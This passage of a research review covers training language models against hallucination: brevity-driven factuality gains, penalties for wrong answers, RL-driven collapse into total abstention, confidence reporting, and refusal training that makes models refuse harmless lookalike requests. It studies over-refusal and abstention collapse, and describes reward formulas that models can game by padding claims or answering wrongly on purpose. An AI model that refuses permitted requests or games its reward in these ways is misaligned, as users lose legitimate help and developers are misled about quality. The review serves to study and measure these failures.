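Neither measure captures vagueness well. ANAH-v2 has a label for sentences that contain no facts, and Gu and colleagues count these as free of invention. That may be why, on their own test questions, the number of acceptable sentences rose by 19% but the number of correct facts measured by FactScore did not rise. In their sample answers, the original model describes the hei-tiki, a Māori pendant, as carved from greenstone and traditionally worn by women, both of which the reference text supports. The trained model omits these facts, calls the pendant's purpose poorly documented and repeatedly refers to the Māori people's rich history and cultural heritage.

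*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) gives a better idea of how much brevity alone can achieve, though it used supervised fine-tuning instead of preference pairs. Mistral-7B-Instruct wrote biographies, a classifier reading its internal state picked out the claims the model appeared to treat as true, and the model was then trained on those claims. The share of correct claims rose from 29.6% to 76.6%, while the number of claims per biography fell from 63.1 to 10.5. A control version trained on similarly short biographies, with claims picked at random, reached 53.4%, so about half the gain came without any selection for truth. The proportion was roughly a third for one of the other two models and half for the second.

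Independent replication has weakened the case for these methods. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) reproduced five methods, two that train on ready-made judgements of responses and three that use reinforcement learning. They did not test Tian's method or Mask-DPO. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each method and compared the results on two sets of long answers and two of short ones. No method improved significantly on the original model, except in two results on long answers.

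One of the five, *FLAME* (2024), builds its biography pairs much as Tian and colleagues did. In a separate run on a 70-billion-parameter model, Amatya and colleagues confirmed its accuracy on biographies, with a FactScore of 54.2% against the published 47.9%. They could not confirm that the model reached this accuracy without becoming less helpful. A judge model preferred the trained model's answers to those of a version without the factuality training in only 37.7% of comparisons, against 51.2% in the original paper.

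They trace much of the trouble to what the rewards measure. In FactGRPO, a reinforcement-learning method, the main part of the reward is

S / (1 + T)

where T is the total number of claims. Four correct claims out of five earn 0.67 and 16 out of 20 earn 0.76, although both answers are 80% correct, so the model gains by adding claims. The formula also doesn't check whether a claim is relevant, and 36% of the model's biographies contained supported claims that had nothing to do with the request. When Amatya and colleagues removed irrelevant claims from the scoring, precision fell by 4 to 15 points for every method that gave long answers.

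The original results may still be right despite these failures, because the replication trained small adapters instead of whole models, and its FactGRPO run had only a tenth of the published training. But the failures suggest that the gains depend heavily on the set-up. Amatya and colleagues found that switching the judge model or the source of evidence changed the scores more than any of the methods did.

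### Questions about things that are not in the picture

A model can't respond to a multiple-choice test by writing less. *FINER* (Xiao, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used such a test for models that answer questions about images. Its "negative queries" are questions with a false premise. If a picture shows a cat and a door frame, a negative query might ask whether the model can see a cat and a pillar. The correct option denies this and names what is there. Training penalises the wrong answer, such as a claim to see the pillar.

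The training data covered objects, their attributes, the relations between them, and "what" questions that describe an object wrongly. For each type, Xiao and colleagues wrote true and false versions of a question, with a preferred and a rejected answer to each. In the test, a model scored a point only if it answered both versions correctly. The true version works as a lookalike request. The table gives the scores for InternVL-3.5-8B.

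| Training | Objects | Attributes | Relations | "What" questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.2% | 71.9% | 49.8% | 25.5% |
| DPO, false versions only | 75.8% | 75.2% | 52.4% | 29.8% |
| DPO, both versions | 76.5% | 78.3% | 64.1% | 36.1% |
| Imitation, false versions only | 47.4% | 59.7% | 53.8% | 38.7% |
| Imitation, both versions | 37.5% | 49.5% | 55.2% | 18.9% |
| DPO, objects only | 78.8% | 76.4% | 54.2% | 28.7% |
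| DPO, attributes only | 71.3% | 76.7% | 56.8% | 26.5% |
| DPO, relations only | 69.2% | 73.0% | 66.7% | 24.1% |
| DPO, "what" questions only | 75.9% | 75.3% | 55.0% | 46.5% |

The model trained on the false versions alone did better than the original model on every type, but adding the true versions helped much more, especially with relations. The reason is probably the same as in Li and colleagues' work on contradictions, where the training data also contained acceptable replies very similar to the bad ones.

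The imitation runs used only the preferred answers, which makes this one of the few experiments to compare training with and without the rejected ones. Imitating the preferred answers to both versions halved accuracy on objects, while DPO on the same questions raised it slightly. We can't attribute the whole difference to the penalty, because DPO also keeps the model close to its starting point, but the preferred answers clearly weren't enough by themselves. Imitating answers to only the false versions lowered the model's accuracy on a separate test of whether objects are present from 91.5% to 69.1%, probably because the model had started to say "no" too often. DPO on the same false versions instead raised it to 93.1%.

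The model trained with DPO on everything also improved on other tests. Its score on HaloQuest, which includes questions about objects that don't exist, rose from 62.4% to 73.5%. Its average on six tests of general ability rose from 68.1% to 68.7%, so it had not become too cautious to answer ordinary questions.

For objects, relations and "what" questions, training on that type alone gave the best result on it, better even than training on the full mixture. For attributes, the mixture did better. Xiao and colleagues conclude that the model learns a general pattern of rejecting false premises, and the results on relation questions partly support this. Training on relations raised the score on those questions by 17 points, and training on any other single type raised it by between 4 and 7. But training on attributes or relations alone made the model worse at objects, which would be surprising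 if it had learned to check every part of a question against the picture.

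## Penalties for wrong answers when the model may decline

If ordinary reinforcement learning gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for everything else, a model can only gain by guessing instead of admitting that it doesn't know. Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured how such training affects responses to unanswerable questions. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 30% of a set of unanswerable mathematics problems before the training and 8% afterwards. The rate also fell in the three other models they tried, and on factual questions.

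In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that most training and testing rewards guessing. They propose penalising wrong answers, giving abstention zero or partial credit, and telling the model how large the penalty is. Several groups have since turned the proposal into a reward for reinforcement learning. Unlike preference pairs against invented facts, this reward always gives the model an acceptable alternative to a wrong answer, which is to decline.

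### The threshold for answering

Suppose a right answer scores +1, a wrong answer −λ and abstention 0. If the model's answer is right with probability q, its expected score from answering is

q − λ(1 − q) = (1 + λ)q − λ

This is positive when

q > λ / (1 + λ)

So the model should answer when its chance of being right exceeds this threshold and decline otherwise. The threshold is 50% for λ = 1, 75% for λ = 3 and 90% for λ = 9. Under the ordinary reward (λ = 0), the threshold is zero, so the model should always guess.

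Suppose λ = 3 and the model is asked 100 questions. It has a 0.9 probability of answering each of the 50 easy questions correctly and a 0.2 probability for each of the 50 hard ones. Answering an easy question gives an expected score of 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6, and answering a hard one gives 0.2 − 2.4 = −2.2.

| Policy | Easy questions | Hard questions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | +30 | −110 | −80 |
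| Answer nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Answer only the easy questions | +30 | 0 | +30 |

### How training can end in silence

A rational agent would choose the last policy, but Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* that a model trained by gradient steps can end up with the second.

The choice to answer can be modelled as a gate that opens with probability σ(v), where σ is the logistic function and v is a logit that training adjusts. In the simplest case, one gate controls all 100 questions. The average score per question is then −0.8σ(v), so training can improve it only by closing the gate. Answering the easy questions raises the score, but answering the hard ones lowers it by more.

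Developers usually add a term that should prevent such drift. The KL divergence measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of its starting version, and the training objective subtracts β times this distance. For a gate that started at v₀, the slopes of the two parts are

score: −0.8 σ′(v)

KL term: −β(v − v₀) σ′(v)

where σ′(v) = σ(v)(1 − σ(v)). The factor σ′(v) appears in both and vanishes as the gate closes, so the pull back towards the starting model fades along with the push towards silence. The table follows a gate that starts out answering 88% of the time, with β = 0.05, a high value by usual standards.

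| v | Chance of answering | Average score | Push towards silence | Pull back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | −0.70 | 0.084 | 0 |
| 0 | 50% | −0.40 | 0.200 | 0.025 |
| −5 | 0.7% | −0.005 | 0.0053 | 0.0023 |
| −10 | 0.005% | −0.00004 | 0.00004 | 0.00003 |

The two forces balance only at v = −14, where the model answers about one question in a million. Meanwhile, the average score keeps rising towards zero, so a developer watching the training curve would see steady improvement.

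Complete silence also incurs only a small KL penalty. For this gate, the divergence is −log 0.12, or about 2.1. Multiplied by β, that gives a penalty of 0.11, while silence improves the score by 0.70. Standard reinforcement learning doesn't compute the KL divergence in the opposite direction, with the two models swapped. If it did, the penalty would grow without limit as the gate closed, and the model would keep answering at least occasionally.

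### What the proof needs

Training pushes the shared gate to close only if answering everything loses points on average. With λ = 1, answering all 100 questions in the example would earn +10, so training would not push the gate to close. But the condition is easy to meet. On AA-Omniscience, a factual benchmark that uses λ = 1, only three of more than 36 leading models scored above zero when it launched in 2025.

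The questions must also share a single decision about whether to answer. If every question had its own gate, each gate would settle at v₀ + m/β, where m is the expected score from answering that question. In the example, this value is 14 for the easy questions and −42 for the hard ones, so the model would answer only the easy half, as it should.

A real model falls between the one-gate and 100-gate cases, because it has some sense of which questions are hard. Che and colleagues analyse a gate that combines a shared bias with a bounded signal about the question. They simulated two types of question with the example's probabilities, 0.9 and 0.2, but with λ = 4.5. Even with a strong signal, the model answered no questions after 10,000 training steps, although the best policy would answer 46.9% of them. The model can recover by giving the signal more weight, but this happens very slowly because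 it rarely answers and so gets little feedback.

Finally, the model must be able to decline during training. The version of the proof that covers whole responses also assumes that the model produces answers and refusals with separate weights. An ordinary Transformer doesn't, so the evidence for real language models comes from experiments.

### Collapse in two language models

Che and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on short factual questions with λ = 4.5, which puts the threshold at 82%. The questions came in two groups. The model answered 15–35% correctly in the first, which made up 80% of the training mixture, and at least 90% correctly in the second. It had to start each response with either a token for answering or a token for refusing.

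In all three runs, the median probability of answering 500 high-accuracy questions kept out of training fell from 1.000 to below 0.01 within ten steps. By step 8,000 it was at most 0.00002. The model could still answer correctly, getting 94–97% of these questions right when forced to respond.

In a control, the researchers removed the score from the hard questions and left everything else unchanged, and the median stayed at 1.000 in all three runs. So penalties on questions the model should decline had taught it to decline questions it could answer. At the end of the original runs, the gradient from the score was zero and the gradient from the KL term was below 10⁻⁹, as the theory predicts.

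Qwen2.5-7B differed in two ways. Given the option to decline, it answered only about half of the questions it could answer, even before training. It also recovered after collapsing by step 10 and answering almost nothing for about 6,000 steps. By the end, its median probability of answering the easy questions was 1.0, but the mean was only 0.65, so many of them still went unanswered. This was a single run, and few developers would keep training a model that had stopped answering for 6,000 steps in the hope that it recovers.

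Both models belong to the same family, and the researchers built the training mixture so that answering everything would lose points. The forced choice at the first token is also artificial, because a chat model can decline at any point and in any words.

Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, provide some evidence without that restriction. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on questions from NaturalQuestions, a set of real search queries, with λ = 1. Before training, the model answered 38.7% of these questions correctly, so answering everything would have lost points overall. During training, it quickly began declining more questions and gave fewer correct answers. With the smallest batch size, it soon declined every question.

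Automatic grading can make the losses look larger than they are. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that a valid answer may be marked wrong if the reference list is incomplete. With λ = 3, each such mistake lowers the model's score by four points. Che and colleagues checked 3,600 graded answers by hand and estimated the true accuracy on the hard questions at 30–35%, compared with a measured 23%. Even after this correction, answering every question would have lost points.

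### Group normalisation cancels the size of the penalty

GRPO, the algorithm in many of these experiments, samples a group of G responses to each question and converts each reward r_i into an advantage:

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training makes a response more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose the model declines seven times out of eight and answers once. If the answer is right, its advantage is √7, or about 2.65. If it is wrong and λ = 3, the mean is −0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.992, so the advantage is (−3 + 0.375)/0.992 = −2.65. With λ = 9, both the numerator and the denominator are three times as large, so the advantage is still −2.65.

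A rare wrong answer therefore counts as much as a rare right one, whatever penalty the developer chose. The effective λ is 1 and the effective threshold is 50%. With a nominal λ of 3, training encourages the model to answer questions it has a 60% chance of getting right, although under the rule it should decline any below 75%.

This happens only when the model averages well below one answer per group. When it answers more often, the chosen penalty again has some effect. On questions between the two thresholds, training lowers the answer rate when it is high and raises it when it is low, so the rate settles at roughly 1/G. The group size therefore determines how often the model answers. Che and colleagues confirmed on a small trained gate that λ has no effect when answers are rare. Their runs on full models used a method without this normalisation, so the normalisation can't have caused the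 collapse in those runs.

Once every response in a group is a refusal, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that question. Some versions of GRPO discard such groups and sample new ones. Each training step then moves the model further but needs many more samples. The average effect per sampled response stays the same, so discarding groups can't stop the drift.

### Reporting confidence instead of declining

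Che and colleagues propose to take the option of declining out of training. The model answers every question and also reports a confidence c between 0 and 1. If Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

αY + 1 − (Y − c)²

The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of how well stated probabilities match outcomes. For an answer that is right with probability q, the slope of the expected reward with respect to the reported confidence c is 2(q − c), so the expected reward is highest when c equals q. The slope doesn't vanish when c is far too low or too high, so the model can't get stuck at an extreme the way a gate can. After training, the developer has the system withhold any answer for which c is below λ/(1 + λ).

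The term αY removes the incentive to answer wrongly on purpose. Without it, a model with a 40% chance of being right earns 0.76 on average by reporting 0.4, but could earn 1 by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and reporting 0. With α = 2, which the experiments used, the model earns 1.56 on average for the honest attempt and still earns 1 for the deliberate mistake. With any α above 1, greater accuracy raises the expected reward at every level of q.

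In the simulation with a strong signal, this method answered 44.2% of the questions and reached 97% of the best possible score. The table gives the results for the language models. Coverage is the share of the high-accuracy questions that the model would answer at the 82% threshold. A lower Brier error is better.

| Model | Coverage | Accuracy | Brier error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, early in training | 47% | 43% | 0.27 |
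| Qwen2.5-1.5B, end (three runs) | 78–81% | 69% | 0.22 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, end (one run) | 98% | 94% | 0.05 |

The models did not stop answering, but it is less clear that they learned to tell which of their answers were right. A model that is right 69% of the time and always reports a confidence of 0.69 has a Brier error of 0.69 × 0.31, or about 0.21. At 94% accuracy, always reporting 0.94 gives an error of about 0.06. If the accuracy and the Brier error cover the same questions, the trained models' confidence reports were hardly better than these constant ones. In that case, much of the improvement may come from the reward for correct answers, which taught the models to get more questions right.

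It is also still unknown whether the method works when models state their confidence in words, because the researchers read confidence from the network's internal state with a small added component. The researchers cite earlier evidence that a model's stated confidence reflects its commitment to an answer more than its chance of being right.

Separating the report from the decision lets the developer change λ without retraining. A fixed penalty, by contrast, builds in one attitude to risk, as *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) points out. Its method states the required confidence in the prompt and trains the model to answer or decline accordingly, so it needs no outside rule. An earlier method of this kind, Explicit Risk Thresholding, did not teach the model to behave differently for different targets.

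### Rewarding refusal is a penalty on wrong answers

Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, trained search agents, which are models that look up information before answering. Their agents earned 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and r for declining. No reward here is negative, but a wrong answer still costs the model the r it could have earned by declining. GRPO's normalisation removes any constant added to all rewards and any common scale, so we can subtract r from each reward and divide by 1 − r without changing the training:

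right: 1; declined: 0; wrong: −r / (1 − r)

This is the earlier scoring rule with λ = r/(1 − r), and its threshold is r. A refusal reward of 0.8 corresponds to λ = 4. With a reward of 0.05, a rational agent declines only when its chance of being right is below 5%.

The researchers started from either Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct ("from scratch") or a version that had first been trained to imitate 5,000 searches by a stronger model. They tested both on three sets of questions that require combining several facts. Precision is the share of given answers that were right, whereas accuracy also counts declined questions as failures.

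| Start | Refusal reward | Accuracy | Declined | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 0 | 49.3% | 1.7% | 50.0% |
| From scratch | 0.05 | 0% | 99.9% | 0% |
| From scratch | Adaptive | 45.9% | 24.6% | 59.1% |
| After imitation | 0 | 55.2% | 1.2% | 55.9% |
| After imitation | 0.2 | 48.8% | 23.9% | 64.9% |
| After imitation | 0.8 | 42.6% | 44.1% | 74.7% |
| After imitation | Adaptive | 52.9% | 19.2% | 66.2% |

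When training started from scratch, a reward of just 0.05 for declining produced almost total refusal. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to declining being much easier than searching. Group normalisation probably made it worse. An untrained agent often gets every attempt at a question wrong, and in a group of only wrong answers and refusals, the refusals get the same positive advantage whether the reward is 0.05 or 0.8. Gao and colleagues found that such groups were the most common kind among those that influence abstention. Once refusals dominate, training favours answering only when the agent's chance of being right is above 50%, instead of 5%, and an untrained agent will rarely reach that.

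After imitation training, the agents found enough right answers to avoid collapse. Raising the reward for refusing then made them more precise but less often useful. With a reward of 0.8, precision rose by about 19 points and accuracy fell by 13 points.

### Making the reward depend on the question

The adaptive reward in the table starts from p, the rate at which an earlier version of the agent answered that question correctly. The basic reward for declining is

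1 − p^γ

where p counts as at least 0.05. The researchers call γ a "courage" factor, and the results above use γ = 0.2. A question that the agent gets right half the time then earns 0.13 for a refusal, and one that it never gets right earns 0.45. A second part of the formula compares the share of refusals in each batch with the expected share. If the agent refuses too much, the reward falls, reaching −1 when it refuses everything. Declining is then worse than a wrong answer, which is probably why the agent trained from scratch did not collapse.

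The fairest comparison is with the fixed reward of 0.2. Both versions answered about 28% of the questions wrongly, but the adaptive one got 52.9% right and the fixed one 48.8%. Whether the adaptive version also beats the fixed reward of 0.8 depends on how heavily mistakes are penalised. If a right answer gains one point and a wrong answer loses one, the 0.8 version scores 0.29 per question and the adaptive version 0.25. Zhang and colleagues prefer the adaptive version because they judge the agents by the harmonic mean of precision and accuracy, which penalises mistakes less. They also seem to have picked γ = 0.2 from the same test results, and they tested only one model.

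KARL uses the group of responses to each question to decide how to reward refusals, so it doesn't need a separate estimate of difficulty. If at least one response is right, it treats the question as solvable and gives right answers +1 and both wrong answers and refusals −1. If none is right, refusals get +1 and wrong answers −1. To keep the model from refusing too often early on, half of the questions in the first stage of training use the ordinary reward, which gives refusals no advantage over wrong answers.

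Gao and colleagues trained only on NaturalQuestions, then tested on it and on three other sets, which cover trivia, biomedical questions and multiple-choice science questions. The table gives the shares of questions that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered right and wrong; it declined the rest. The fixed reward is +1 for a right answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer.

| Test | Before: right / wrong | Fixed reward: right / wrong | KARL: right / wrong |
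|---|---|---|---|
| NaturalQuestions | 38.7% / 55.3% | 34.9% / 11.5% | 42.7% / 16.7% |
| TriviaQA | 71.6% / 27.1% | 61.4% / 6.3% | 67.9% / 8.6% |
| BioASQ (biomedical) | 55.8% / 43.9% | 39.0% / 4.0% | 57.7% / 9.5% |
| ARC-Challenge | 81.7% / 18.0% | 71.9% / 10.0% | 80.0% / 10.9% |

The biomedical result is good evidence of transfer. Training included nothing on that subject, so wrong answers there are new breaches, and they fell from 43.9% to 9.5% without any loss of right answers. The fixed reward reduced wrong answers even more, but the model also stopped answering many questions it had previously got right. The same happened on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of varied reasoning puzzles, where the model trained with the fixed reward declined 28.1% of the time and its accuracy dropped from 64.3% to 53.4%. With KARL, it declined 11.3% of the time and its accuracy dropped only to 62.5%.

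KARL's test for a solvable question is crude, though. If a model has a 10% chance of being right, a group of eight attempts contains at least one right answer 57% of the time, and in those cases the reward penalises declining, which encourages guesses that are not allowed under the rule with λ = 1. The reward also has no setting for the size of the penalty for a wrong answer. With a three-point penalty for each wrong answer on NaturalQuestions, the model trained with the fixed reward would roughly break even, while the KARL model would lose 7.4 points per 100 questions.

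### Questions that nobody could answer

All the training questions in KARL have answers, and the model only has to identify the ones it can't answer correctly. Other questions are unanswerable because they lack information or rest on a false premise. Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, tested whether declining carries over to these questions. They trained on 656 factual questions and tested on AbstentionBench, which covers six kinds of problem: unknown answers, unclear intent, outdated information, missing context, false premises and subjective questions.

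Their method leaves the rewards at +1, 0 and −1 and changes the advantage of a refusal after normalisation. If a share p̂ of the attempted answers to a question were right, each refusal gains

1 − 2p̂

A refusal gains 1 when every attempt failed and loses 1 when every attempt succeeded. Making this change to the reward itself would also shift the group's mean and reduce the advantage of the rare right answers to hard questions. When Pan and colleagues tried this, accuracy fell by 0.76 points.

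According to the abstract, TIAR achieves the best results in five of the six categories, but the detailed results don't support this. They cover one set of questions per category and use F1, the harmonic mean of the share of unanswerable questions the model declined and the share of its refusals that were justified. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, TIAR scored highest outright only on false premises, with 58.2 against 58.0 for the fixed reward, and tied for first on unknown answers. Differences this small from a single training run could be chance. The methods it was compared with were also all trained to abstain, so the comparison doesn't show how well the original model could already do so.

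Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, do compare their trained model with the original, and they ask for a more useful reply than a bare refusal. In one of their examples, the problem is to find x² + y, but y is not defined, and a good response points this out. They first trained a 3-billion-parameter model to imitate examples of such replies in several subjects. They then used reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, about 30% of them unanswerable. On an unanswerable problem, the reward for declining was 0.3, or 1 if the model also identified what was missing. On an answerable problem, the reward was 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for a refusal.

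| Training | Declined unanswerable questions | Also identified the problem | Declined answerable questions | Accuracy on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.4% | 0.6% | 18.8% | 48.8% |
| No unanswerable questions | 4.4% | 3.1% | 0.5% | 67.5% |
| No penalty for needless refusal | 82.4% | 63.8% | 36.2% | 46.1% |
| Full method | 68.1% | 55.1% | 20.4% | 57.2% |

Without the penalty for needless refusal, the model declined more than a third of the questions it should have answered. The penalty reduced this to 20.4%, close to the starting rate, and kept most of the gain on unanswerable questions. Learning to decline still lowered accuracy on answerable questions, where the full method scored about 10 points below training that left out unanswerable ones.

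This test drew on the same collections as the imitation examples. The gains were much smaller on two benchmarks not used in training. On Abstain-QA, the model declined 40.1% of unanswerable questions, up from 30.0%, while false refusals rose from 15.3% to 16.8%. On SelfAware, it declined 91.4% of unanswerable questions, up from 82.3%, but Liang and colleagues give no rate of false refusals there, so the model may just have become more likely to decline any question.

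## Refusal training and harmless requests that get refused

Models are also trained to refuse harmful requests. Most of this training has the model imitate written refusals, and only some of it penalises harmful answers with a low reward. Both kinds show what a model learns from a set of bad cases. A model that learns to refuse any request containing the word "kill" will also refuse to explain how to kill a Python process (stop a running program).

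### A test made of lookalike requests

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) is an early test of whether models refuse harmless requests. It contains 250 harmless questions that share vocabulary with harmful ones, such as where to buy a can of coke, and 200 harmful questions for contrast. The harmful versions change as few words as possible, so "kill a Python process" becomes "kill a person". The researchers read every response by hand.

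| Model | Harmless: full refusal | Harmless: partial refusal | Harmful: full refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, original system prompt | 38% | 21.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 2, no system prompt | 14% | 15.6% | 97.5% |
| Mistral-7B, no system prompt | 0.8% | 0.8% | 23.5% |
| Mistral-7B, safety system prompt | 9.6% | 9.2% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 2% | 97.5% |

Röttger and colleagues blame the refusals on "lexical overfitting", meaning that the models react too strongly to particular words. They suspect that words like "killing" occurred mostly in harmful requests during Llama 2's safety training, but they couldn't check because Meta had not published the data.

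Some of the responses can't be explained by a reaction to particular words alone. When asked how to kill someone in the game Call of Duty, Llama 2 declined to give such advice "whether in a video game or in real life". When asked about killing time at an airport, it first refused and then listed harmless ways to pass the time. In both cases, the model had evidently processed the context but refused anyway. Refusals also depended on the system prompt, since removing it cut full refusals from 38% to 14% without changing the model's weights.

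Newer models soon answered nearly all of these questions, so Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) automated the writing of harder ones in *OR-Bench*. One model wrote harmful requests and turned each into five harmless ones, and three other models voted on whether the results were harmless. This produced 80,000 prompts. A smaller set, OR-Bench-Hard, holds about 1,000 prompts that at least three large or recent models refused.

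Refusal rates on the Hard set are high partly because of this selection. Some of the refusals may also be correct. Cui and colleagues estimate that up to 1.8% of the 80,000 prompts that pass the vote are harmful. That would be up to about 1,400 prompts, which is more than the whole Hard set, and a harmful prompt is more likely than a harmless one to be refused by several models.

### Removing the harmful part of a training request

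To find out where false refusals come from, researchers need to control the training data. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, started from a version of Llama-3-8B that another developer had retrained to stop refusing, and taught it to refuse again. Their supervised loss has two parts:

α Σ −log π(refusal | harmful request) + (1 − α) Σ −log π(helpful answer | harmless request)

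With α = 1, the model trains only on refusals. With α = 0.2, refusals get 20% of the weight and helpful answers get the other 80%.

Next, they had GPT-4o remove the harmful part of each harmful training request and keep everything else. They call what remains a refusal trigger, because it contains harmless cues that the trained model may have learned to associate with refusing. GPT-4o also rephrased each trigger at three levels, each further from the original. The table shows one example at each level, while the refusal rates cover the full set of requests.

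| Version | Filing-cabinet example | Before training | Refusals alone | 20% weight on refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless version | Access a filing cabinet and retrieve office documents "legally and securely" | 3.6% | 100% | 71.4% |
| Level 1 | The same request in other words | 3.2% | 100% | 70.6% |
| Level 2 | The word "legally" is gone | 3.2% | 99.6% | 64.3% |
| Level 3 | "Safely obtain documents from an office environment" | 2.0% | 96.4% | 45.4% |

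The harmful original asked how to break into a locked filing cabinet and steal sensitive documents from an office. The harmless version replaces "break into" with "access" and "steal" with "retrieve" rather than only deleting words, and GPT-4o has added a phrase about legality. So sensitivity to a few violent or criminal words can't explain a refusal here. The remaining cues are the cabinet, the office documents and the form of the request.

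The results for refusals alone are weak evidence about triggers, since a model trained only to refuse may refuse almost anything. In the last column, which is more informative, the refusal rate drops by 26 points as the requests move away from the training data, as we would expect if the model had tied refusal to the content of those requests. The model still refuses even the loosest versions nearly half the time.

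Xue and colleagues also compared a Llama 2 model's internal representations of everyday requests with those of the triggers, after training it on refusals alone. The everyday requests it refused were closer to the triggers than the ones it answered. This result may be partly circular, because they measured similarity at the final token, and *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) reports that models represent refusal mainly at the tokens that follow the user's instruction. Two requests could look alike there simply because the model was about to refuse both.

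### Matched harmless examples

The harmless examples in the training data mattered a great deal. Xue and colleagues first used about 22,000 general instructions and answers from Alpaca, a public dataset, then replaced them with only 248 matched examples, each pairing a harmless version of a training request with a helpful answer. The first five rows of the table show how often the model refused harmless requests, and the last two show how often it complied with harmful ones.

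| Test | Before training | Generic harmless data | Matched harmless examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday requests (Koala) | 5.0% | 57.2% | 21.1% |
| Grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) | 0% | 95.75% | 0.99% |
| Database queries (SQL-1K) | 0.8% | 99.1% | 5.4% |
| Harmless half of JailbreakBench | 10% | 96% | 56% |
| OR-Bench-Hard | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
| Complied: SORRY-Bench | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |
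| Complied: HEx-PHI | 84.6% | 0% | 2.1% |

Triggers can't easily explain the mathematics result, because a word problem about apples shares almost nothing with a request to rob an office. More likely, the model learned to answer only requests that resembled Alpaca and to refuse the rest. The harmful and harmless halves of the generic data differed in many ways, so the model could separate them without learning what made a request harmful. The matched examples removed the other differences, so the model could fit the data only by responding to the harmful part. This carried over to mathematics and databases, which neither half of the matched data was about. A second model, Qwen2.5-7B, refused 30.4% of the mathematics problems when trained with generic data and none when trained with matched examples.

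The match has to be close. When Xue and colleagues trained on less closely matched versions instead, the model refused 54.6% of the everyday requests with level-2 versions and 60.3% with level-3 versions, about as many as with the generic data. Close matches also helped in Li and colleagues' work on contradictions and with the questions about things missing from a picture.

Matched examples also have drawbacks. Compliance with harmful requests rose nearly sixfold on SORRY-Bench, where Razin and colleagues' DPO runs had also made models refuse less. The model still refused 59.2% of the harmless requests in OR-Bench-Hard. Xue and colleagues write that their method brings false refusals below the starting level, but their own results for this model show more false refusals than at the start on all five tests.

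They counted refusals by looking for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot". Röttger and colleagues had compared this kind of phrase matching with reading the answers by hand. Phrase matching counted GPT-4's answer about disposing of a dead hamster as a refusal because it opened with condolences. Overall, it gave GPT-4 a refusal rate of 13.2% on harmless questions, compared with 8.4% by hand. Errors of this size can't explain a fall from 96% to 1%. They matter more for the harmful requests, where a refusal in unusual words counts as compliance, so part of the rise from 1.4% to 8.0% may reflect a change in how the model worded its refusals.

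### Training with a reward instead

Xue and colleagues also trained the same model with PPO, which tests an actual penalty on harmful responses. A rule checked whether each response was harmful, and a KL term kept the model close to its starting version.

| Test | Before training | Generic harmless data | Matched harmless examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday requests (Koala) | 5.0% | 6.7% | 4.4% |
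| Grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Harmless half of JailbreakBench | 10% | 67% | 18% |
| OR-Bench-Hard | 16.8% | 98.5% | 57.1% |
| Complied: SORRY-Bench | 85.7% | 8.2% | 25.3% |
| Complied: HEx-PHI | 84.6% | 0.3% | 9.7% |

Even with generic data, the model kept solving mathematics problems and answering everyday requests, unlike the models that defaulted to abstaining when wrong answers were penalised too heavily. Its false refusals were concentrated on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, and on OR-Bench-Hard they were almost as common as after imitation training. The KL term may have kept the model from refusing ordinary requests, so this comparison can't settle whether training with a reward spreads refusal less widely than imitation does.

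Matched examples again reduced refusals of harmless requests, but the drawback was larger here. The model complied with a quarter of the harmful requests in SORRY-Bench, three times as many as with generic data. A developer might reasonably prefer the model trained on generic data, even though it refuses more harmless requests.

### Stock refusal sentences

Refusals used in training tend to open with a stock sentence such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", followed by reasons. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, tested whether this sentence contributes to false refusals. They fine-tuned base models, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions, on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 harmful requests.

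Their most direct experiment used five words: drug, kill, money, steal and shoot. Each version of the training data paired the stock sentence with one of these words, so that it opened only the responses to harmful requests containing that word (about 51 of the 256). The other responses left it out and gave reasons for declining. Kim and Kim then measured how often Llama-3.1-8B complied with 50 harmless requests for each word. The middle column below averages the four versions that paired the stock sentence with one of the other words.

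| Word in the harmless request | No stock sentence | Stock sentence attached to another word | Stock sentence attached to this word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | 80% | 83% | 70% |
| Kill | 82% | 82.5% | 76% |
| Money | 60% | 42% | 36% |
| Steal | 64% | 65.5% | 52% |
| Shoot | 88% | 88.5% | 72% |

Compliance was lowest in the last column for all five words. The requests and the reasons stayed the same across versions, so the extra refusals came from pairing a word with the stock sentence. This word-specific drop averaged about 11 points. It was smaller for "money", where compliance fell by 18 points whichever word was paired with the stock sentence, and by only a further six points, or three requests out of 50, when that word was "money" itself. The model still answered 72% of the harmless requests about shooting, so it had not learned the rule "refuse if the request contains *shoot*".

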